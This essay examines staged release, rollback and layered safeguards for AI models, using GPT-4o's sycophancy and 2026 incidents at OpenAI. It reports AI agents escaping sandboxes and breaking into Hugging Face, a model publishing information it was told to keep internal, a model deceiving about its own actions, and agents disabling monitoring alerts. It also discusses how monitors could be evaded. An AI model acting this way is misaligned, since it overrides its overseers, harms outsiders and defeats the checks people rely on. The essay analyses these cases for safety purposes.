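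Other harm from GPT-4o built up more slowly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began to receive strange emails in March 2025 from people who thought that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. In August, it released a new default model, GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Detecting the problem, deciding what to do and acting took about five months from the first emails. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

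One of those who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who took his own life in April 2025. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, his father said that ChatGPT had isolated Adam and encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months. The family is suing OpenAI, but the dates matter for rollback whether or not its account is accurate. Adam died before the 24 April update, when the version in service was probably the one from late March, to which OpenAI returned on 28 April. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

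Rollback, like a robotaxi's emergency stop, is only as safe as the state it leads to. Restoring an earlier version undoes the latest update's changes but leaves any fault that both versions share.

### How many uses reveal a failure

If a failure occurs independently with probability *p* on each use, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, a trial of 100,000 uses will probably show no dangerous answers. If a trial of *n* uses shows no failures, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

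| Uses in the trial | Chance of at least one failure, if the rate is 1 in a million | Highest rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 10% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 million | more than 99.9% | 1 in 3.3 million |

A service that handles a billion uses a day could give 30,000 dangerous answers a day after full release, even if a trial of 100,000 uses produced none.

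Monitoring also misses failures. Suppose it detects 1 dangerous answer in 50. The company then needs 150 million uses, which produce about 150 dangerous answers, to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting one. That takes 15 days at 1 per cent of a billion daily uses and less than four hours at full release, but the same 150 dangerous answers occur either way. Staged release reduces the number of failures after detection. If the company needs two days to decide and act, another 20 dangerous answers occur at 1 per cent exposure and another 2,000 at full exposure. Staged release therefore prevents the most failures when the company responds slowly or people take a long time to recognise harm.

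A staged release prevents little harm if the company moves to the next stage before problems appear. OpenAI completed the April update in about a day. If a chatbot takes three months to draw someone into a crisis, a two-week trial on 1 per cent of users will end before the first case, and everyone else will have the update by then.

Harm from an update is even harder to detect when some people would suffer the same harm without it. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users, or 560,000 out of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them may have had the condition anyway. Suppose an update raises the share by a tenth, to 0.077 per cent, which would mean another 56,000 people. In a trial with 100,000 people on each version, about 70 and 77 people would be expected to show signs, and a gap that size often arises by chance. To have an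 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, the company would need about 2.4 million people in each group and a reliable way to recognise the signs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from small tests. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that produced a safe answer once may still have a 2 per cent chance of producing a dangerous one. Asking it 100 times would give an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous answer for every test question, take the ten highest values, and fit a line that shows how the highest value grows with the number of questions. They then extend the line to the number of questions expected in real use.

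The method was tested on questions meant to obtain instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 questions from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across all tests of the worst question, the method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler method. These are good results for such a large extrapolation, but the method assumes that the test questions resemble real ones. Somebody also has to name the dangerous behaviour first, so the method could help with listed hazards that are too rare to appear in tests, but not with behaviours nobody is looking for.

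GPT-4o's flattery in April was common, so OpenAI's trial must have been large enough to include many examples of it, but none of the company's measures counted them as failures.

### A limited release inside OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI began a smaller release, giving only its own staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this limited, monitored use exposed unwanted behaviour that the evaluations before deployment had missed. The model sometimes kept pursuing a goal when earlier models would have stopped at a restriction and returned to the user. Its individual steps could look acceptable even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

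OpenAI paused access. Its researchers turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. They also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Then they replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions that the safeguards still missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

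This is a better example of staged release than the April update, because OpenAI found the fault while few people were using the model and did not expand access until it had responded. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same incidents it had studied before building them, and the model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay. OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions since access resumed, so outsiders cannot work out what failure rate the clean record rules out.

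One incident shows the limits of pausing. The model found a significant improvement on a public benchmark in which people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the result only in an internal OpenAI channel, but it posted the result on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it. One of the six came from a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which another company was evaluating.

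The information was a harmless training technique. If it had been dangerous, closing the post would not have helped, because *t*<sub>h</sub> was only the time it took somebody to read and copy it. So even a model that only staff can use may harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Where rollback is weak or impossible

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes how AI companies should respond when a released model proves dangerous. Its advice is limited to models whose developers control access. If a company publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, other people can keep copies, and restrictions become largely unenforceable. Developers also have less control if a business partner holds the weights, so the paper recommends contracts that oblige partners to carry out a withdrawal.

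Cloud providers could still stop some copies, because most large-scale AI services run on their machines. They could help identify who is running a dangerous model and shut it down, but they could not stop someone running a copy privately. For released weights, a developer has to make the safety argument before release, since the later stages cannot be reversed.

Leaked information is just as hard to recall. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model. Closing the user's account contains the incident only if the design has not spread. If it has, the company can still stop the model from helping the next person, but it cannot recall the design.

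Some failures happen too fast for people to stop. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars in under an hour. For such cases, O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic limits, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. But an automatic limit needs a measure that gets worse when the system fails, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

Restoring a model may also require restoring what it depends on. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), this can include particular data definitions, search indexes and processing steps. An old model running with new data may fail in new ways, so engineers need a record of the full combination they want to restore. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o, partly to avoid introducing new problems.

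Users can come to depend on a version that the company wants to withdraw. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to it, for example as a companion, and 6 per cent expressed both attachment and dependence on it for work. One user called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business". These percentages cannot show how common attachment was among users generally, because people who post under a campaign's slogan are not typical users.

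A model that flatters and comforts people gives them a reason to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. The independence premise fails here in an unusual way, because the fault that calls for a withdrawal also creates resistance to it. OpenAI could still overrule its users, but it had commercial reasons to listen to them. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he linked to goals that included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

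OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that users revolted again, partly because they found the newer model cold. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first removal, recommends gradual changes, clear notice and a short period in which both versions are available. This would be kinder to attached users and would probably make a withdrawal easier. It would also expose people to the old model for longer, so it suits an outdated model better than a harmful one.

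### The case for releasing in stages

Supporters of staged release argue that some risks cannot be found before release, and O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons. Test methods are immature, and a general model has too many possible uses to test them all. Some failures arise only when the model interacts with other systems or with malicious users, and some take time to develop. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it could tell it was being tested. A model can also become more capable after release, when people connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it.

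Engineers who run machine learning systems say much the same. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* cites an interview study whose title quotes one of them as saying "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". The paper treats staged deployment, rapid rollback and continuous evaluation as established ways to compensate for what tests cannot show. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggests that developers may need different release strategies for different levels of risk, and should stop or recall a model whose risk remains unacceptable.

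O'Brien and colleagues also treat rollback as a range of measures. A company can block particular users, limit how often people may use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. Smaller measures are less disruptive, so managers may be willing to take them earlier. If a hospital relies on the model, the company can keep the hospital connected while cutting off everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance what would trigger each measure and who may order it, and to arrange substitutes for customers whose work is critical to safety. In one imagined incident, the security team shuts down a model before dawn without waking the chief executive, because the plan gives the team that authority.

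O'Brien and colleagues present withdrawing a released model as a backup to careful testing, and warn that competition may tempt companies to rely on it too much. A cautious company that withdraws a model loses customers to a rival that keeps a similar one on the market. They mention two early cases: Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Both models were easy to withdraw partly because few people had come to depend on them.

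A company could make its claim about rollback testable by stating, for example, that if a new version doubles the rate of a measured harm, it will notice before more than 1 per cent of users have the version and restore the old one within six hours. An outside examiner could then plant a harmless fault in a canary release, without telling the monitoring team, and time the response. This test would provide evidence about *t*<sub>detect</sub>, *t*<sub>decide</sub> and *t*<sub>act</sub>, but not about *t*<sub>h</sub>.

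### The public as testers

The main moral objection is that a staged release tests a product on people who did not agree to take part. Raine made this objection to the senators by quoting Altman, who had said on the day Adam died that companies should release AI systems and get "feedback while the stakes are relatively low". "Low stakes for who?" Raine asked. He also cited reports that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to beat a competitor, and asked the company to withdraw the model if it could not guarantee that the model was safe. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT five months after his testimony.

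No release is free of risk, and starting small exposes fewer people than releasing to everybody at once. That is a reasonable defence when a hazard could not have been found otherwise, but a poor one when the company already knew about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic had a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's own published principles discouraged sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people engaged "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

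The low average also hides who bears the risk. A trial that pleases 99.9 per cent of its users can look like a success while the remaining 0.1 per cent, perhaps people who are lonely or prone to delusions, are seriously harmed. They may be the least likely to complain, since they often value the chatbot most. A company that releases in stages therefore has to look for harm among these users specifically, rather than wait for the average to change.

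Some hazards can be found without exposing the general public to them. A shadow deployment could have compared the old and new versions' answers to the same questions without showing anyone the new answers, and it would have revealed the extra flattery if someone had measured it. It could not have revealed how people change over months of conversation, because that depends on their reading the answers. A company needs volunteers who know what they are testing to study those changes. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to add an optional trial phase for some releases and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be small. However, people who volunteer for trials may be more confident and better informed than the users at greatest risk, so even a careful trial could miss the people the product harms most.

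## Layered safeguards at AI developers in 2026

Staged release limits harm only once a company releases a model, but in 2026 some AI models harmed outsiders while their developers were still testing them. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour were not running. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that by October, AI progress had outpaced several of the practices that developers use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge during development.

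Developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) now support their safety claims by testing each model for a list of dangers and by surrounding it with layers of protection that should work whatever the model does.

### Risks on the list

OpenAI keeps its list of hazards in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests its models for abilities that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that could let AI speed up its own development. It tracks a risk this way only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either instantaneous or irreversible. These are reasonable criteria for deciding where to focus effort, but requiring a risk to be measurable excludes unlisted hazards, because nobody can measure a danger that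 nobody has thought of. In the first version of the policy, OpenAI had planned separate work to find new categories of risk as they emerged, which it called "unknown unknowns".

Few developers promise to look for previously unknown risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Their policies named categories such as cyberattacks but defined no process for detecting anything else.

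Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company that searches hard for new risks without promising to do so would still score zero. The law gives companies little reason to make that promise. California can fine a large developer up to a million dollars if the developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that commits to searching for unknown risks therefore takes on a legal risk that a developer with a vaguer policy avoids.

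OpenAI's incident reports give examples of the hazards that a search might find. In September 2026 the company began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six from the previous six months, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). In one case, models uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them. A developer might well list data theft as a hazard without thinking of a model that publishes a file in order to cite it. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often its models misbehave.

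Anthropic also combines a list of hazards with more general claims. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of companies' policies, quotes a commitment, apparently Anthropic's, to make a hazard-directed argument that identifies "the most immediate and relevant risks" from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, works through particular routes by which a model might cause a catastrophe. It also argues that the company's models probably had no consistent dangerous goals and that its monitoring would make sustained sabotage difficult. It judges the risk to be very low but not negligible. The general claims would also apply to routes missing from the list, if the company is right about the models' goals.

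### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from its scores. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI safety cases can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges each time models become more capable.

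The first set of recommendations in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* is about alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers intend. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for reward hacking, in which it earns a high score by a trick, such as deleting the tests a program has to pass. They should clean the training data, check it by hand and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should track how often a model recognises that a task is a test, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. The automatic graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, because a model that is rewarded for its reasoning may learn to keep its plans out of it.

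The recommendations on containment and monitoring depend less on knowing what a model might do wrong. OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models work) with partly trained versions of the same models, and to close any gaps they find. It also wants each agent's actions recorded in storage that nobody can alter. It recommends monitoring each run live, with serious alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before it leads to harm.

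OpenAI also proposed rules for managers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior people, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. Those in charge of a run should be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, such as in training data for another model. Without such a record, a company could roll back the misaligned model but leave its faults in a model trained on its output.

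A veto gives a doubtful manager real power. But everyone on that list works for the company that wants the run to go ahead, so the arrangement is less able than an outside reviewer to correct a shared blind spot. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the guidelines would be enough, but thought they would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

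### Four layers at three stages

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published on 18 November, the company extended the argument to the rest of a model's life and described it as defence in depth. It has four layers:

1. Alignment makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful.
2. Sandboxing limits what the model can reach.
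3. Blocking safeguards stop particular actions, such as sending sensitive data to an unauthorised destination.
4. Monitoring looks for misbehaviour in the model's reasoning and actions, so that people can step in.

OpenAI relies on different layers of safeguards as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. During research it cannot yet count on alignment, so it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, blocking safeguards and live monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

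The argument makes several separate claims, some of which depend on a list much more than others.

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dangerous abilities are below set levels, or extra safeguards are in place | Listed risks | Tests for the tracked categories |
| Training has not rewarded cheating | Mainly listed risks | Checks on training data and scoring |
| The model is honest and keeps to its instructions | Mainly listed risks | Alignment tests before each stage |
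| Forbidden actions do not go through | Listed risks | Tests of the blocking rules |
| A model in training cannot reach the internet | Generic defence | Attempts by strong models to break out |
| Monitors notice misbehaviour | Both | Known incidents, replays and checks of unflagged activity |
| Staff can stop a run quickly | Generic defence | Timed shutdowns |

The sandbox is the closest equivalent of a reactor's containment building, because it confines the model regardless of what the model tries to do. Its coverage is good during training, when nearly all the harm a model could do to outsiders would have to pass through the network. But a model becomes useful only when people open the sandbox and let it read messages, change code and visit websites. When the most people are exposed to the model, OpenAI therefore relies mostly on alignment and blocking rules, which depend more on someone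 having foreseen the problem.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after alignment tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. This is good evidence that a failed test can block a release. But the testers were looking for these faults, so it is little evidence about faults for which there is no test.

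### Pauses, a restart and a replay

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI added new monitoring during the pause. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

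On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

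Before OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found flaws nobody at OpenAI had known about. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. The flaw could hardly have been on a list of security hazards, so reviewing the list could not have found it. Its discovery also suggests that other such flaws remain.

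OpenAI then tested its new monitoring by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from the July incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident. If staff had taken their full 30 minutes to decide, they would have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape. The systems that run OpenAI's models have a built-in control that can halt further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works even if the researchers in charge of a run have not provided their own way to shut it down.

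The recoverability condition would therefore have held in July with more than 29 hours to spare. But those agents took 30 hours, and a model that already had a stolen password might need only minutes. The engineers had also studied the incident before they improved the monitors, so the replay was likely to succeed even if the system cannot catch anything else.

The recording also cannot show how agents would react to these monitors, because the agents in July were not working under them. Agents that know somebody is watching might split a plan into innocent-looking steps, leave it out of their written reasoning or interfere with the alerts. Diario TI adds that the replay was the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. The September escape is better evidence, because nobody chose it to test the system and the monitors caught it live. But it was a single case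 and, like the July incident, an escape to the internet.

OpenAI's monitoring partly addresses the problem of unknown misbehaviour. Its first stage uses activation probes, small programs that check for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. The company is still studying whether the probes detect forms of misalignment it does not know about, so it sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they did not flag to the next stage, where another AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.

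Suppose the probes completely miss a new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in *k* separate pieces of activity. By the same formula as for a trial release, the chance that at least one of them reaches the reviewing model is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>. This chance is 5 per cent for one occurrence, about half for 14, and 95 per cent for 59. If the reviewer recognises the problem only half the time, a 95 per cent chance of detection requires about 119 occurrences. Random checking is therefore a good way to discover a habit that a model repeats, such as uploading files to cite them, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous act.

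OpenAI could also use the sample to estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewer found three real cases in a month's random sample, the best estimate would be 60 cases in all the unflagged activity, with a 95 per cent range from about 12 to 175. The estimate would be rough, but an outsider could compare it from month to month, which the replay does not allow. It would also include any behaviour that the reviewing model classified as wrong, even if nobody had listed it.

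### Whether the layers fail together

Most of these layers are software, and the agents they restrain are good at changing software. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system for monitoring its models. It had no "satisfying explanation" and was examining whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

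The model itself could be the shared cause that defeats several layers. Suppose that a model attempts something harmful in 1 run in 1,000, that the sandbox fails in 1 run in 100, and that the monitors miss 1 incident in 100. If the failures are independent, all three occur together in 1 run in 10 million. But a model that attempts something harmful may also try to escape the sandbox and evade the monitors. If it escapes 1 time in 10 and evades the monitors half the time, all three layers fail in 1 run in 20,000, which is 500 times as often. Testers therefore have to measure the sandbox and the monitors against a model that is trying to defeat them, rather than rely on failure rates from ordinary runs.

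In a 2025 paper, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined how far methods of aligning AI share their failures. They compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways such techniques can fail. Because they reasoned about the techniques instead of counting failures, their comparison can identify pairs that may fail together but cannot supply the rates for a calculation like the one above.

OpenAI's layers are more varied than a set of training techniques, since a network barrier and a trained habit of honesty have little in common. Its monitors are more closely connected to alignment. They work best when a model writes down what it intends to do, so OpenAI measures monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If training taught a model to hide its intentions, it would damage both alignment and monitoring. OpenAI tries to prevent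 this by keeping the graders away from the chain of thought.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers limit how far AI can surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company suggested perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations as common benchmarks.

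A limit of this kind does not require anyone to list what a more capable model might do. It ties progress to how well one of the generic defences is working. However, perplexity is only a rough measure of capability, and a model can become better at predicting text and harder to monitor at quite different rates, so the limit would be only as good as the tests of monitoring that go with it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in common limits, which it acknowledged by citing the cost of pausing in September when its competitors did not pause.

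### Analysing hazards more systematically

Some researchers think developers adopted general defences before doing the basic work of identifying hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, points out that companies' safety policies mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic method of identifying hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likewise finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

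Mylius proposes systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and a colleague describe in a handbook and that engineers use widely in aviation and other hazardous industries. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including people, programs and AI agents, and the feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, then work out what might cause each one.

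Applied to OpenAI's order to pause a training run, the four ways might produce the following entries.

| How the command goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | An agent has switched off the alert, so staff do not know there is a problem |
| It does harm | The pause also stops the program that was recording the agents' actions |
| It comes at the wrong time | Staff stop the run after the data has left |
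| It lasts for the wrong time | A manager restarts the run before anyone has closed the gap |

Every command gets all four questions, so analysts cannot stop when they run out of ideas, as they can with a list of causes. The engineers at the Large Hadron Collider gained something similar by asking how the signal for a beam dump could behave before they asked what might disturb it. An analyst who reached the first row would want to know who can edit the alerts, and might have asked this before agents edited them, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

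Mylius tried STPA on an imaginary AI company whose research agent might send secret code to outsiders. He followed one of 18 hazards and selected four unsafe commands to study, without claiming that they were the most important. He concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. This is plausible, but a fair test would give experts with and without STPA the same system and the same number of hours. He also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the company had done the analysis earlier. Like OpenAI's replay, that finding is about past incidents.

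The analysis also depends on its first list, which sets out the losses. All six in Mylius's example are losses to the AI company, such as stolen research, fines and damage to its reputation. A break-in at another firm would count only if it led to one of these. He notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses, and the July incident is a good reason to do so.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the engineering practice that made safety cases useful. In other industries, engineers start the case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Many of the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched cover only a finished model at the time of release. In effect, the developer claims that the model is safe because tests did not find a problem.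 Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their design. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step in the argument that an aircraft is safe.

It is hard to dispute that the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI if developers do not adopt the methods used there. OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet this criticism by requiring a safety case during training. They also repeat part of the problem, because a separate case for one stage can miss a hazard that arises from how stages connect. A model's habit of hiding its reasoning, for instance, begins in training but may cause harm after release. Feakins and colleagues object to this kind of division and want managers to consider the risks of a new design before building it, for example a design that performs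 better but obscures the model's chain of thought.

A defender of AI developers could answer that the comparison with an aircraft engine has limits. Engineers choose the shape and material of each engine part for known reasons, but nobody chooses the individual abilities that a language model acquires in training. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence about a model's behaviour than about an engine's, and the safety argument has to rely more on tests. This is a reason to expect more residual doubt in AI safety cases, but it does not excuse starting them late. The York case study covers two hazards that developers already have on their lists, deceptive behaviour by a model and help with weapons of mass destruction, so it is more useful for learning how to control a known hazard than how to find a new one.

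### Resilience outside the company

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put much of the protection outside the AI developers. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and that governments should make resilience their main policy. They favour measures that help whichever forecast of AI proves right, an approach similar to the robust planning used for London's water supply. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because those companies would become single points of failure.

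They would also place many defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish an advertisement from a fraud. An email provider can scan for fraudulent messages without knowing which model wrote them, or whether a person did. Outside defences have an independence that a developer's own layers lack, because a training failure at OpenAI does not weaken an email company's spam filter or a bank's password rules.

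Events in 2026 support the part of the argument about outside defences. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so those organisations' security already serves as a further layer, whether or not they agreed to that. But the same events raise doubts about the premise that there will be time to adapt. A company can improve its security if attacks become more capable over several years, but would struggle if they did so over a few months. Resilience also helps least against irreversible harm, such as the spread of a pathogen's design. Narayanan and Kapoor consider sudden, uncontrollable advances unlikely, and their policy is much easier to defend if they are right.

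### What governments ask about unlisted risks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers show voluntarily that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also run a structured search for other risks on the same scale and include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. A regulator would find it much easier to check that a company had tested for a named risk than that it had searched hard enough for others. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and Californian law. It applies parts of the company's Preparedness Framework, which includes a list of tracked risks.

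American agencies have concentrated on responding to incidents. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov summarises them under five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under these practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained it before agents resume work, and notify the government.

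The agencies define an incident as an agent acting without instruction in a way that undermines its operator's rules or safeguards, whatever the reason. This makes the practices useful against causes that nobody has listed. The NRC took a similar approach after Fukushima, when it defined an emergency by the loss of power and cooling. The practices do not cover harm from a model that breaks no rule. When GPT-4o flattered its users in April 2025, it was doing what its training had rewarded, and the practices would not have counted this as an incident.
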